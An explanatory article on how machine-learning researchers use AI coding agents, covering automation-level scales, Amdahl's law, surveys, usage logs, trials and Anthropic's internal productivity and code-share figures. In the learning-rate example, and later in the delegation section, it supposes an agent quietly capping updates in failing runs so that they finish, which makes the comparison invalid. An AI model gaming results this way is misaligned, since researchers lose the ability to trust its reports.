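# How machine-learning researchers work with AI coding agents: the evidence from 2025 and 2026

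## Coding agents, research work and the kinds of evidence

A coding agent is an AI system that reads and edits files, runs commands and acts on the results over many steps. The best known are Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. Both run on large language models, as chatbots do, and differ from chatbots mainly in that they can change things on a computer. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) describes how the company's own work has changed. Until 2025 its staff asked chatbots for short snippets of code and pasted them into an editor. Then agents began to write and edit whole files, and by 2026 they could run the code themselves and pass hours of work to other agents.

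Coding agents suit machine-learning research unusually well because the experiments are programs, the measurements are text files, and repeating an experiment takes computer time rather than laboratory work. In many groups, agents now write most of the experiment code while researchers set the goals. People disagree about how much this has sped up research, partly because they measure different things.

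### One small experiment

Suppose a researcher is training a small language model and wonders whether a different learning-rate schedule would help. Training changes the model's internal numbers in small steps to reduce its error, called the loss. The learning rate sets the size of each step, and the schedule sets how that size changes over the run. Her code keeps the rate constant, so she asks the agent to compare that with a rate that falls along a cosine curve, running each three times with everything else equal, and to report the loss on text the model has not trained on.

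The agent searches the project folder for the file that sets the learning rate. It adds a function for the new schedule and a switch between the two, then starts a run of a few dozen steps to see whether the program works. It does, so the agent launches the six full runs and reads their logs as they go. Some hours later, all three cosine runs stop with an error on the last step, which the short test never reached, because the new function looks up a value one place past the end of a list. The agent reads the error message, corrects the line and restarts the three runs. When they finish, it collects the six final losses, draws the curves and writes a paragraph about them.

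A coding agent works in a loop. The model receives the request and a record of everything so far, and produces a command. Ordinary software runs the command and adds its output to the record, and the model produces the next command. The loop continues until the model writes a closing message or the person steps in.

Suppose the constant learning rate gave losses of 2.31, 2.34 and 2.36, and the cosine schedule gave 2.29, 2.33 and 2.35. The cosine schedule's average loss is lower, and so better, by about 0.013. But runs with identical settings differ by 0.05 or more through chance alone. The researcher might drop the idea, do more runs, or suspect that nobody tuned the constant rate properly, which would make the comparison unfair.

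Correcting the faulty lookup behind the crash does no harm. But if the cosine runs had failed because the loss diverged, the failure would have been a finding about the schedule. An agent could still have made those runs finish, for instance by capping the size of the updates in those three runs only. The plot would have looked fine, but the comparison would have been invalid, and only someone who read the code changes would have known.

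In this example the person chooses what to do and the agent works out how, and the same split appears in a large dataset. Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026) analysed about 400,000 Claude Code sessions from October 2025 to April 2026, where a session is one continuous piece of work between a person and an agent. In a typical session, people made most of the planning decisions and Claude made most of the execution decisions. Claude also did more work per instruction when the person knew the subject well. The users came from many occupations, so the pattern is not specific to researchers.

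### Six phases and six levels

The learning-rate experiment covers only a corner of what an AI laboratory does. For a fuller map, many writers now use Epoch AI's *Toward an O\*NET for AI R&D* (2026). Epoch AI is a research organisation that tracks trends in AI, and O\*NET is the standard American database that breaks about 1,000 jobs into tasks. Its entry for computer research scientists opens with "Analyze problems to develop solutions involving computer hardware and software", which could describe almost anything. Epoch AI's researchers wrote a finer list of more than sixty tasks in six phases:

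- Decide: what to work on, what to continue, where to put people and computers. Spending a day on learning rates at all is a decision of this kind, and so is scaling up a promising training recipe.
- Design: research ideas and engineering specifications. Here, two schedules, three runs each, everything else equal.
- Build: code and datasets. The new function and the switch.
- Run: training and evaluation runs, hardware, and the servers that deliver models to users. Watching the six runs and restarting three of them falls here, as does keeping a large cluster of machines healthy.
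- Analyze: experiments, models, deployments and other people's work. Judging whether 0.013 means anything.
- Communicate: findings, feedback, status and decisions. A note to colleagues saying that the cosine schedule made no clear difference.

OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) sorts the company's own agent use by these phases, and the short definitions above follow its wording. An older, rougher division separates the research scientist's job from the research engineer's. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), the report of an expert workshop held in July 2025, assigns forming hypotheses, designing experiments and interpreting odd results to the scientist, and writing experiment code, watching for crashes and fixing bugs to the engineer. At the time of the workshop, AI systems appeared most useful for the engineer's work.

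Epoch AI also rated each task from 0 to 5 by how far current AI automates it. The last column of the table shows the scale for one task, looking after training runs overnight.

| Level | Epoch AI's definition, condensed | Looking after runs overnight |
|---|---|---|
| AL0, not used | AI adds nothing | The researcher reads the logs herself |
| AL1, marginal | Handy now and then for lookups, brainstorming or polishing text; the work itself does not change | She asks a chatbot what an error message means |
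| AL2, assists | Real speed-ups on parts of the task; the person mostly drives and reviews everything | The agent writes a script that plots the loss, and she watches the plot |
| AL3, collaborates | AI does large chunks under close direction; the person makes the calls and joins the pieces | The agent diagnoses each crash and proposes a fix, and she approves each restart |
| AL4, leads | AI completes most of the task from a high-level request; the person supervises, corrects and approves | She asks for six finished runs and checks the repairs in the morning |
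| AL5, autonomous | End to end with little or no human involvement | The agent finds and repairs faults, and nobody looks |

Anthropic uses the label "AL", for Automation Level, when it applies the scale, according to Raj (2026), *AI is now building AI*, in the newspaper Business Standard. Anthropic uses this scale when it says that its model Claude "leads" 26% of the company's AI research and development. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* (2026) describes AL5 in Anthropic's terms, as a system that would spot a problem, work out what needed doing, develop and test a solution, and deploy it, all without a person. Because AL5 covers several phases of work, it seems more demanding than Epoch AI's rubric, which rates one task at a time.

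Epoch AI's ratings come from its own researchers' judgment, and it calls them "quite subjective". The scale doesn't measure the quality or importance of the work. A laboratory could reach AL4 on forty small tasks and AL1 on choosing what to train next, and an average over tasks would hide the difference.

### Amdahl's law

Suppose a project takes ten working days, six of them spent on implementation. If agents make implementation ten times faster, those six days become 0.6. The other four days, spent choosing the question, thinking about results and writing up, stay the same. The project now takes 4.6 days, which is about 2.2 times faster.

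This is Amdahl's law, a rule that computer engineers use to work out how much a program gains when one part of it speeds up. If a fraction *p* of the work becomes *s* times faster, the whole becomes

1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

times faster. With *p* = 0.6 and *s* = 10 that is 1/0.46, or 2.17. Better agents would not help much from there. At a hundredfold speed-up of implementation the project becomes 2.46 times faster, and even instant implementation gives only 2.5. Halving the other four days, with implementation still ten times faster, would give 3.8. Anthropic reports having met the effect in practice: as agents produced more code, human review of that code became a new bottleneck.

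Much depends on *p*, but there is little evidence about it. The 60% here is an illustration. AI researchers interviewed by Epoch AI in 2024 described forming hypotheses as fast and implementation as time-consuming, which suggests that *p* is large but doesn't give a number. An Anthropic study has figures for scientists across all fields. According to *Anthropic 揭秘科学家用 Claude 都干啥*, a November 2026 article about the study on the Chinese technology site IT之家, scientists typically spend 27.6% of their working time on data analysis, 28.6% on collecting data, 16% on writing and communication and 7.1% on ideas and hypotheses. Making data analysis alone ten times faster would make the whole job only 1.3 times faster. If everything except ideas and hypotheses took no time, the whole job would be about 14 times faster.

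The law assumes that people keep doing the same mix of work, but when implementation takes less time, researchers may run five experiments where they used to run one. Some of the extra experiments will be worth having. METR (2026), a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, allowed for this when it estimated what an eightfold increase in merged code per day at Anthropic implies for research. (Merged code is code accepted into an organisation's shared codebase.) It used several standard economic models, including the Cobb-Douglas function, in which more of one input partly makes up for a shortage of another. In the simplest version, with half of working time spent on coding, eight times the code gives the square root of eight, or about 2.8, times the output. All of METR's models put the gain above 2x, on the big assumption that a line of code is worth as much as it was before 2025.

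Agents also don't shorten training runs. A model that takes twelve hours to train still takes twelve hours when an agent starts the run. OpenAI names computing power as a limit that may matter more as other bottlenecks ease.

### Four kinds of evidence

Researchers call the gain from AI "uplift", meaning how much more a person gets done with it than without it, so 2x means twice as much. Usually the same work wasn't also done without AI, so researchers have to estimate or construct the comparison, using surveys, usage logs, controlled trials or replays of past sessions. Benchmarks score agents on prepared tasks without making this comparison. Chan, Padarath and colleagues (2026) note in *Measuring AI R&D Automation* that current benchmarks mostly test software engineering and that it is unclear how far the scores translate into productivity at work.

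Surveys rely on respondents' own estimates of how much AI helps them. In March 2026 Anthropic asked 130 of its research staff how much they produced with its newest model compared with having no AI, on projects they would have taken on anyway. This is hard to estimate accurately, even for people with no reason to favor the product. In a report on its own survey, METR (2026) notes that participants in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their time by 40 percentage points on average. It adds that surveys have tended to show larger gains than field experiments, though nobody knows by how much surveys overestimate the gains.

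Some of the gap may exist because people are measuring different things. According to Diario Popular's *Anthropic acelera casi al doble el desarrollo de sus modelos* (2026), some Anthropic employees said in informal polls that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster, while METR put the company's model progress at about 1.9 times its earlier pace. The first figure describes a person's work and the second a whole company's results, and Amdahl's law alone would make them differ. Surveys are still the natural way to learn why people keep a task for themselves, or whether they trust an agent's output.

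Usage logs record what agents and users did, so they don't depend on anyone's memory. They can show which tasks people hand over, how often they interrupt, and how both change from month to month. In the study of scientists, Anthropic compared 207,000 research sessions with a questionnaire answered by 528 scientists, and data analysis and writing ranked highest in both. This agreement gives some reassurance about what people use AI for, but it does not settle how much time they save.

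The weak point of logs is task substitution, meaning that people with an agent do things they would otherwise have skipped. Anthropic reports that in April 2026 Claude made over 800 fixes to a class of errors, which the engineer in charge thought would have taken a person four years. Those years shouldn't count as time saved, because nobody would have spent them on the fixes, but any method that compares each finished task with the human time for that task does something similar. METR (2026) therefore treats the time savings it found in agent transcripts as a soft upper bound on real uplift.

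Researchers often use language models to make these measurements, too. In Anthropic's data, an AI judge decides whether a session succeeded. METR used a model to estimate how long each task would have taken a person, and found these estimates to be within a factor of 2 to 3 of human ones. Epoch AI, which adapted the method to code changes in the Codex project, warns that METR's check does not apply to its own numbers, because its model saw the changes and not the full transcripts.

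Controlled trials provide a comparison with work done without AI. METR's early-2025 trial randomly assigned developers' tasks to be done with or without AI. Across 246 tasks, work took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval about 2% to 40%), according to a participant's account on domenic.me. Complex Systems' *The great developer speed-up, with Joel Becker of METR* reports that the 16 developers had predicted that AI would speed them up, and afterwards still believed it had made them 20% faster. A survey could not have detected this discrepancy. But trials are small and slow, and this one tested tools that are now well out of date.

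Trials of AI coding tools have also become harder to run. METR (2026), in an update on its later trials, reports that some developers refuse to work without AI. If the people or tasks that would benefit most from AI drop out, the measured effect is too low. Lower pay for participants made this selection problem worse. Timing individual tasks also becomes unreliable when a developer has several agents working at once.

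Replays of past sessions test judgment more than speed. Anthropic took real sessions from early 2026 and found 129 moments where a researcher had gone in an unhelpful direction. It showed models only the work up to that point and asked for the next step. A separate Claude, which could see how the session had ended, then judged whether the model or the researcher had made the better suggestion. The best model won 64% of the time. On another 127 moments, where the researcher's move had been strong, the models won only about 20%. Most of the gap between those figures could come from how Anthropic picked the moments, so replays are better for comparing models with each other than with people. Nobody carried out the models' suggestions, so the judge had to rate them without seeing their results.

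Chan and colleagues argue for combining such measures, since the faults of one can offset those of another. This is difficult for outsiders, who can run trials and surveys but need records held by AI companies to study detailed logs and replays of work inside them. Toner and colleagues found that public knowledge of AI research automation depends almost entirely on "patchy, voluntary releases" from the companies.

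## Anthropic in 2025: a survey, interviews and usage logs

*How AI is transforming work at Anthropic* is one of the fuller voluntary releases. Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its engineers and researchers in August 2025, interviewed 53 of them, and analysed 200,000 transcripts of internal Claude Code sessions from February and August, then published the results in December. The company's best models that August were Claude Sonnet 4 and Claude Opus 4, which newer models have since overtaken, so the figures are most useful as a baseline for 2026. The reasons people gave for handing work to an agent, or for keeping it, are probably less dated.

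### Who answered, and what Anthropic asked

Sixty-eight people responded to posts in Anthropic's internal chat channels. To get a wider spread, Anthropic also picked 20 research and product teams and wrote directly to between five and ten people in each, 207 in total. The 64 who replied (31%) make up the rest of the respondents. Anthropic interviewed the first 53 people to respond.

Anthropic acknowledges that people with a keen interest in Claude, or strong opinions about it, may have been more likely to answer, and that staff may have overstated Claude's benefits because their answers were not anonymous. The questionnaire, Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey*, begins with a box for the respondent's name.

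All the survey's figures for the year before come from memory. Respondents estimated their use of AI twelve months earlier and their current use on the same form, and those who had joined within the year were recalling a previous job. Anthropic also asked about "Claude/other AI tools" for the earlier date but only about Claude for the present. Respondents who took the question literally would have left out the other tools they now used, which would make the growth look smaller than it was.

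Respondents chose ranges, such as 40–60%, instead of writing a number, so any average depends on the value Anthropic assigned to each range, presumably the midpoint. The highest option on the productivity question was a gain above 100%, which has no midpoint.

Anthropic asked each person whether they did more research or more engineering, but it published both groups' answers together. This makes the results less useful for studying researchers, whose work may differ considerably from that of product engineers. Anthropic also asked people to forecast how much work would involve Claude in August 2026, and how much they could fully delegate by then. It did not publish the forecasts, although they would now be easy to compare with what happened.

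### More use, little full delegation

On average, respondents estimated that they used Claude in 59% of their work, up from 28% a year before. They estimated that it made them 50% more productive, up from 20%, and 14% said they had more than doubled their output. The most common use was fixing errors, which 55% of respondents did with Claude every day, compared with 42% for understanding existing code and 37% for writing new features.

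But more than half of respondents thought they could "fully delegate" only 0–20% of their work. This was the lowest range on the form, so it included both people who never accepted anything unchecked and people who handed over a sixth of their work. Anthropic didn't define "fully delegate", and notes that some respondents may have taken it to mean no checking and others light checking. Under either reading, people did most of their assisted work in 2025 by going back and forth with Claude and looking over what it produced.

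The 50% gain is harder to interpret. If Claude helped with 59% of the work and the rest took as long as before, the assisted part had to go about 2.3 times as fast for the whole to go 1.5 times as fast (Amdahl's law). But when asked about particular kinds of task, people reported spending only slightly less time and producing a good deal more. So the 50% is a fair measure of productivity only if the extra output is worth about as much as the old output. Respondents estimated that 27% of their Claude-assisted work would not have been done otherwise, and the form's examples of output volume were lines of code, documents and plots, which are easy to produce in quantity.

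Anthropic compares the survey with a figure that doesn't rely on opinion. When its engineering organisation adopted Claude Code, the number of merged pull requests per engineer per day rose by 67%. (A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues review before merging it.) The company takes this as rough support for the survey's 50% figure. The support is quite weak, though, because a count of pull requests doesn't measure their size or value, and agents make it easier to send many small ones. There was also no comparison group of engineers without Claude Code.

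Anthropic also responds to METR's trial, in which experienced developers overestimated how much AI helped them. It argues that its staff have learned which tasks to give to Claude and avoid the large, context-heavy tasks on which METR's developers lost time. This is a good reason to expect bigger real gains at Anthropic, but no reason to think its staff are better at estimating those gains than METR's developers were.

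### What the logs add

Anthropic analysed the logs with what it calls a privacy-preserving tool, probably a version of Clio. In the method described in *Clio* (2024), a language model notes attributes of every conversation, such as its topic, and similar conversations are then grouped so that staff can study the groups. Some of the results below are simple counts, while others depend on a model's judgment of what a person was trying to do.

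| Measure | February 2025 | August 2025 | Source of the number |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest run of tool calls with no human input, average per transcript | 9.8 | 21.2 | Count |
| Human turns per transcript | 6.2 | 4.1 | Count |
| Task complexity, from 1 to 5 | 3.2 | 3.8 | Model's rating |
| Transcripts that involve new features | 14.3% | 36.9% | Model's classification |
| Transcripts that involve design or planning | 1.0% | 9.9% | Model's classification |

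A tool call is one action, such as editing a file or running a command. The complexity scale ranges from 1, for basic edits, to 5, for work that would take an expert weeks or months. Typical tasks at the February average included fixing faulty imports in a Python program. Typical tasks at the August average included building a caching system, which stores results so that a program doesn't have to compute them again.

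The agent did about twice as much between interruptions, on somewhat harder tasks, while people typed a third fewer messages. Anthropic concludes that Claude needed less oversight. That seems broadly right, although the agent may also have taken more actions because it reached the same results by a roundabout route, and people may have sent fewer messages because they had learned to write fuller ones.

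The last two rows are harder to interpret. Anthropic sampled in proportion to usage, so it could measure only how the mix of tasks changed, not whether the total amount of feature work rose or fell. A single transcript could also have more than one label. The tenfold rise in design and planning started from almost zero, and Claude didn't necessarily choose the plan in those sessions. In Anthropic's later sample of Claude Code users in general, people made about 70% of the planning decisions.

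Teams used the agent for quite different work. New features made up 54.6% of usage on the Pre-training team, which helps to train Claude, and much of this was extra experiments. Understanding code made up 48.9% of the Security team's usage. The Alignment & Safety team was among the heaviest users for front-end work (7.5%), often to build data visualizations, although most of its members are not web developers.

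The trend continued after August. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) reports that the average number of human interventions per internal session fell from 5.4 in August 2025 to 3.3 in December, while the success rate on the hardest tasks doubled. Claude judged both difficulty and success. These numbers don't continue the table's row of human turns, which gives 4.1 for August, so the two studies must be counting different things or drawing on different sessions.

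### What people handed over

The interviewees' accounts of how they chose tasks for Claude were fairly consistent. They tended to hand over work with one or more of these features:

- It was easy to verify. One person recommended Claude wherever "validation effort isn't large in comparison to creation effort".
- It was self-contained, meaning a part of the project "sufficiently decoupled from the rest" for Claude to try it alone.
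- The stakes were low. "If it's throwaway debug[ging] or research code, it goes straight to Claude," one person explained.
- It was boring. One interviewee was more likely to start a conversation with Claude when they felt resistance to a task, and less likely when the task excited them. Survey respondents estimated that they wouldn't have enjoyed 44% of their Claude-assisted work.
- It lay outside their own knowledge and looked simple. An engineer who didn't know Linux or the version-control program Git very well left most problems with them to Claude.
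- It would take long enough by hand to justify writing a prompt. One person didn't usually bother with Claude for tasks of less than ten minutes. Another often gave up on explaining how the team's code worked, which Claude had no way of knowing, and did the job alone.

A little arithmetic shows why several of these habits make sense. Let *h* be the time a task takes by hand, *c* the time needed to write the prompt and check the result, and *q* the chance that the result is usable. A person who tries Claude once, and does the task by hand if that fails, spends

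*c* + (1 − *q*)*h*

on average. This is less than *h* only if *c* is less than *qh*.

The one rough estimate of *q* from the period comes from Anthropic's *How Anthropic teams use Claude Code*, a collection of interviews with heavy users. A team of engineers who work on reinforcement learning (training a model by rewarding good outputs) reported that Claude Code succeeded on the first attempt about one-third of the time. With *q* at one-third, a three-hour task is worth a try if prompting and checking take less than an hour. A ten-minute task allows a little over three minutes for both, which is hardly enough time to explain the task.

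The formula is crude because a failed attempt may contain useful code, and people can try again. The data science and machine-learning engineers in the same collection treated Claude like a "slot machine": they saved their work, let it run for half an hour, and then accepted the result or started again, because a new attempt often went better than repairing the old one. A larger problem is that the formula assumes people notice when an attempt has failed. If a faulty result gets through the check, the task appears to take little effort and the error stays in the work.

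This assumption is least safe for tasks outside a person's knowledge. The same data science engineers knew very little JavaScript or TypeScript, the usual languages for web pages, but had Claude write applications as long as 5,000 lines to display how models performed during training. Anyone can see whether such a page loads and draws its charts, but it takes more work to check whether a chart leaves out some of the runs. For this reason, interviewees disagreed about where to use Claude. Some gave it peripheral work to save time, while others used it only for tasks they knew well enough to judge what it wrote. A security engineer described one of Claude's proposals as "really smart in the dangerous way", like the idea of a gifted junior colleague, and thought only an experienced person would have seen the danger.

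The rule about throwaway code also looks doubtful for research. A team may run a script once and delete it, but the result can determine the team's work for the next month. In the learning-rate example, the agent that capped the updates in three runs would have been writing this kind of code.

### What people kept

Interviewees kept for themselves the tasks that involved strategy, design, knowledge of the organisation, or "taste", their word for judgment about what is good and worth doing. "I usually keep the high-level thinking and design," said one engineer, who gave Claude whatever else they could, from new features to debugging. This matches the survey, in which respondents reported the smallest productivity gains on design and planning, and few used Claude for this work every day.

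Some teams supervised the agent more closely when the code was more central to the product. The engineers who build Claude Code let it work unattended on prototypes and features at the edge of the product, and took over when a solution was about 80% complete. For the core of the product, they gave detailed instructions and watched the work in real time.

Many people called the boundary a "moving target" and expected to move it again as models improved. One engineer compared the process to learning to trust Google Maps, at first only on unknown routes, then for the last mile of half-known ones, and finally on the daily commute. The comparison describes the habit well, but it is a weaker guide to when trust is justified. A driver on the wrong road usually finds out within minutes, whereas a researcher with a subtly wrong experiment may never find out.

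### Why some people spent more time

Although the average respondent spent slightly less time on assisted tasks, the answers clustered at both ends of the scale, and some people reported spending much more. When asked why in an optional question, people mostly blamed debugging and cleaning up after Claude, with one mentioning the times "when I vibe code myself into a corner" (vibe coding means accepting an agent's code without studying it). Others found it tiring to understand code that they hadn't written. *The Vibe Paradox* (2026), a study that recorded developers' brain activity as they worked, supports this last point, finding that using an agent did not reduce their mental load.

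Some of the extra time was well spent. One person could now "persist on tasks that I previously would've given up on immediately", and another tested more thoroughly and explored unfamiliar code. The question also covered whole categories of work, so someone who fixed three times as many bugs, at half the time each, would have reported spending more time on debugging even though Claude made each fix faster.

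Anthropic guesses that the people who saved time picked tasks with results they could check quickly, while the others were repairing Claude's code or working in areas where it needed more guidance. This fits the arithmetic above, where checking time largely determines whether delegating saves time. But the company didn't test the idea, and it couldn't say what people did with the time they saved.

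### The paradox of supervision

Several interviewees worried about losing their skills. Most of their work with Claude still needed supervision, which requires reading code and spotting what is wrong with it. They had learned to do this by writing code themselves, so if they delegate the writing, they get less practice while having more to supervise. Anthropic calls this the "paradox of supervision".

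Engineers lose some incidental learning when they delegate to Claude. An engineer who tracks down a hard bug by hand reads a lot of irrelevant documentation and code, but "this entire time you're building a model of how the system works", whereas Claude goes straight to the bug. One interviewee worried less about working without AI than about becoming unable to use it safely. A senior engineer thought juniors were at greater risk, because engineers who had learned the hard way already knew what a right answer should look like.

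*AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) recounts that Bainbridge described this worry in 1983 as an irony of automation: the more an automated system does, the less prepared its operator is to step in when it matters. The paradox matters more because agents also need supervision on hard tasks. According to Axios' *Anthropic study says job impact is more evolution than apocalypse* (2026), another Anthropic study found the largest productivity gains on complex work, where Claude also struggled most and the user's ability to judge the output mattered most.

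The paradox rests on two empirical claims, that good supervision takes skill and that delegation weakens that skill. There is decent evidence for the first. In Anthropic's sample of 400,000 sessions, the agent reached what the company calls verified success, with hard evidence such as passing tests, in 15% of sessions where the user appeared to be a novice at the task, compared with 28–33% for intermediate users and above. When a session ran into trouble, novices recovered to verified success 4% of the time and experts 15%. These comparisons control for the kind of work, its estimated value and the month. However, Claude rated each user's expertise from the transcript, partly by who corrected whom, so a session that went well may have made its user look more expert.

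In those data, though, success depended on knowledge of the subject, and a background in programming added little. People in software jobs reached verified success in 34% of sessions that produced code, and everyone else in 29%. Most of the benefit of expertise came from moving from novice to intermediate. Researchers could perhaps let their programming skills decline and still supervise agents well, if they could still recognize a sound experiment. But many learned to do that by building experiments and watching them fail, and no one has shown that reading an agent's reports is enough to maintain the skill.

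Evidence for the second claim comes mainly from people learning something new. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) summarises a trial by Shen and Tamkin in which professional software engineers learned a new software library. Those who used AI scored 17% lower on a quiz afterwards and weren't significantly faster. Lower scores were associated with delegating to the AI, while those who engaged with its answers tended to keep what they learned. By contrast, Contractor and Reyes found in a trial with 211 participants that access to an assistant raised later unaided test scores by 0.27 standard deviations overall, although people who had it generate text lost their gains once it was gone. Participants in both trials chose how to use the tool, so the link between delegating and learning less may partly reflect who chose to delegate. Neither trial tested whether an expert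 who delegates for a year gets worse at spotting errors, which is what worried Anthropic's senior staff.

Some engineers at Anthropic did not accept that losing coding skills was a problem. One admitted to a decline but thought that "those skills could come back if they ever needed to". Another rejected the idea of getting rusty because it assumes that programming will one day return to the way it was. Two more compared the change to the arrival of higher-level languages, which took over many low-level chores. One of them was glad to have learned to do that work by hand but had little emotional attachment to still doing it. The other saw a drawback, because most engineers had lost a deep understanding of how programs handle memory. The comparison is also imperfect because compilers are reliable enough that programmers rarely check their output, whereas Anthropic's staff in 2025 were still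 checking most of what Claude wrote.

People may also be poor judges of when they need to check. In *The Vibe Paradox*, developers who used the agent on the code they knew least reported more trust in AI than the others did. Experience with agents may improve this judgment. In its 2026 study of autonomy, Anthropic found that Claude Code users with about 750 sessions let it act without step-by-step approval in over 40% of sessions, twice the rate of new users. They also interrupted it more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic interprets this as active monitoring, but acknowledges that experienced users may simply attempt harder tasks.

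The 2025 study did not test anyone's skills, so its evidence of decline comes from self-reports. Some people were already taking precautions. One engineer occasionally solves problems by hand that Claude could certainly handle, explaining, "It helps me keep myself sharp."

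## Anthropic in 2026: who writes the code and who leads the work

Nine months after the survey, Claude was writing most of Anthropic's code, but staff still mostly decided what the code was for. Anthropic explains the change by comparing Claude with an employee who is gaining experience. A new engineer gets a specific fault to fix, such as a broken export button. A more experienced one gets a goal, such as finding out why a network slows down under heavy load, and works out the method alone. The most senior people decide what the team should build next quarter. According to Anthropic, Claude can now work out how to reach a given goal, but it is still much worse than people at choosing goals.

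### Who wrote each line

Before the preview release of Claude Code in February 2025, Claude wrote a low single-digit percentage of the code that Anthropic merged. In May 2026 it wrote more than 80%. Anthropic gets this figure from what it calls an attribution pipeline, which estimates what share of the lines merged into production (the code in live use) came from Claude. Anthropic's description of this method doesn't address mixed work, such as a function that Claude drafted and an engineer half rewrote.

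Anthropic's leaders have publicly put Claude's share at 90% or more, counting scripts and experimental code, much of which is never merged. Anthropic considers its own 80% figure conservative because the pipeline misses some of Claude's lines, and the lines it doesn't credit to Claude include files generated by other software rather than typed by people. The leaders' figure is more relevant to researchers, because experiment code consists largely of scripts, but it is only an estimate.

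Anthropic also says that its typical engineer merged eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024, which allows a rough check on Claude's share. If Claude wrote 80% of that code, engineers were still writing 1.6 times their total daily output in 2024. It seems unlikely that they were typing more code than before they had agents, and one employee hadn't written any for about five months. If engineers had typed exactly as much as in 2024, Claude's share would be 87.5%. So the true share in May was probably closer to 90% than to 80%, provided that both figures count the same kind of code.

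By September Claude's share of Anthropic's code was over 90%, according to the company's prospectus for its stock-market listing. Infobae's *Claude escribió más del 90% del código de Anthropic en septiembre* (2026) points out that the prospectus refers to "contributions" to the code without defining them. A contribution could be a line, an edit or a whole set of changes. The prospectus also doesn't give the proportion of Claude's code that reached production without human edits, so nobody outside Anthropic can tell how much of the rise since May comes from a change in what the company counted.

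Anthropic acknowledges in the prospectus that several of its operating metrics come from internal systems and that no third party has verified them. The company also sells Claude Code, so a figure like this is also advertising. But a false statement in a prospectus carries more legal risk than one in a blog post, which is some reason to believe the number matches the company's records.

### Eight times as much code

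The number of lines of code each Anthropic engineer merged per day stayed flat from 2021 to 2024. It rose in 2025, when Claude started to run code as well as suggest it, and rose faster in 2026 as models worked alone for longer. Anthropic calls the resulting eightfold increase "almost certainly an overstatement of the true productivity gain", because a line count doesn't measure the quality of the code.

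In the learning-rate experiment, an agent could add the new schedule in ten lines, or in a hundred with options nobody had asked for, and the researcher would learn the same thing either way. Anthropic says it doesn't reward staff for lines of code, which removes one motive for padding, but agents can write long programs without one.

The extra code may also be less valuable than the old code. Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, argued on its blog that engineers would probably gain less than 2x even if AI wrote 90% of their code, because AI makes it easy to produce a lot of code of very low value. In March 2026, Anthropic's research staff gave a median estimate of about 4x for their own gain, which is still half the multiple for code.

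Code volume has risen outside Anthropic too. GitHub, which hosts most of the world's software, received about one billion commits (saved sets of changes) in 2025. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of roughly 14 billion a year. The amount of useful software being produced has probably not grown fourteenfold.

The prospectus gives a much larger figure for Anthropic. In the three months to the end of September 2026, the average daily volume of code per engineer was more than 45 times the 2024 average, according to Business Standard's *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs*. If this is the same measure as before, code volume per engineer rose more than fivefold in a single quarter.

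Some of that jump is probably real, since Anthropic's staff were using far more Claude. The value of the company's internal usage, at the prices it charges customers, rose more than 250-fold between January and September. In April it passed the company's monthly spending on staff, excluding pay in shares. But this measures how much work the agents did, and is a poor measure of how useful the work was.

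An average can also hide large differences between people. If 95 engineers merged eight times as much code as before and five engineers using many agents merged 750 times as much, the average would be about 45 times the old volume, but most people's work would have changed much less than that.

### Sessions without corrections

Line counts don't show whether the code works, so Anthropic tracks how often its staff correct Claude, redirect it or take over mid-task. It reports that this rate fell steadily for a year. It also publishes a success rate for internal Claude Code sessions, as judged by a separate Claude. A session succeeds only if the agent clearly did what the user wanted without needing corrections.

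Anthropic groups the sessions into four levels of difficulty, from trivial tasks to open-ended problems. An open-ended problem has no clear specification, and the engineer isn't sure what the answer will look like. Claude's success rate on these problems reached 76% in May 2026, up from about 26% six months earlier.

In Anthropic's example of an open-ended problem, tens of thousands of training jobs started to crash after a routine software upgrade. An engineer gave Claude some text about the incident and access to the cluster of computers running the jobs. Claude went through the running jobs, changing one environment setting at a time, and found that an obscure debugging flag, a switch meant to help people find faults, was triggering the crash. It then reproduced the crash reliably and confirmed a fix. This took about two hours, compared with the two to three days that Anthropic thinks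 a person would have needed.

The problem was open-ended at the start, but its answer was easy to check because the jobs crashed with the flag set one way and ran with the fix. Many research questions lack such a test. If Claude wrongly concluded from six noisy runs that the cosine schedule was better, and the researcher believed it, the session would contain no corrections. The judge might notice the mistake, but only from a transcript that had already convinced the researcher.

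The success rate therefore depends partly on how closely people check Claude's work. If engineers come to trust Claude and check its work less carefully, they will make fewer corrections, and the rate will rise even if the work is no better. Anthropic doesn't discuss this possibility, though it warns that changes in what people ask for can move the rates in the short term. A rise of 50 points is probably too large to come from laxer checking alone, especially as Claude's scores on outside coding tests also rose. Even so, the 76% rate doesn't measure the proportion of open-ended problems that Claude solved correctly.

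The measure is harsh in that a session that needed even one correction doesn't count as a success, even if the result was excellent and saved a day's work. But it doesn't require hard evidence, as "verified success" does in Anthropic's study of 400,000 sessions. This is one reason the rates in that study were so much lower.

Anthropic relies on its staff's opinions to judge how readable Claude's code is. Many thought it was worse than human code in late 2025 and about equal by mid-2026, though not all agreed. Even when code is readable, people may not read it. One employee described days when everything breaks and "I realize I have no idea what I've been up to anymore".

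### The automation index

Writing code is only part of research and development. In September 2026 Anthropic introduced a broader measure, the Anthropic R&D Automation Index, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. The index applies Epoch AI's levels, from AL0 to AL5, to the company's own work.

IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) describes how Anthropic built it:

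1. Anthropic sampled internal work records, Slack messages and other documents from July 2026, and drew up a list of about 15,000 tasks in model development.
2. It grouped these into a tree of 542 categories, of which 378 were at the finest level. That makes about 40 sampled tasks for each of the finest categories.
3. Claude investigated how people and AI carried out the tasks.
4. A separate Claude assigned an automation level.

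In August, Claude led 26% of the work (AL4), up from less than 1% in February. More than 90% of the work was at AL3 or above, so about two-thirds to three-quarters was at AL3 itself, the level at which AI collaborates. Claude didn't reach AL5 in any area Anthropic measured.

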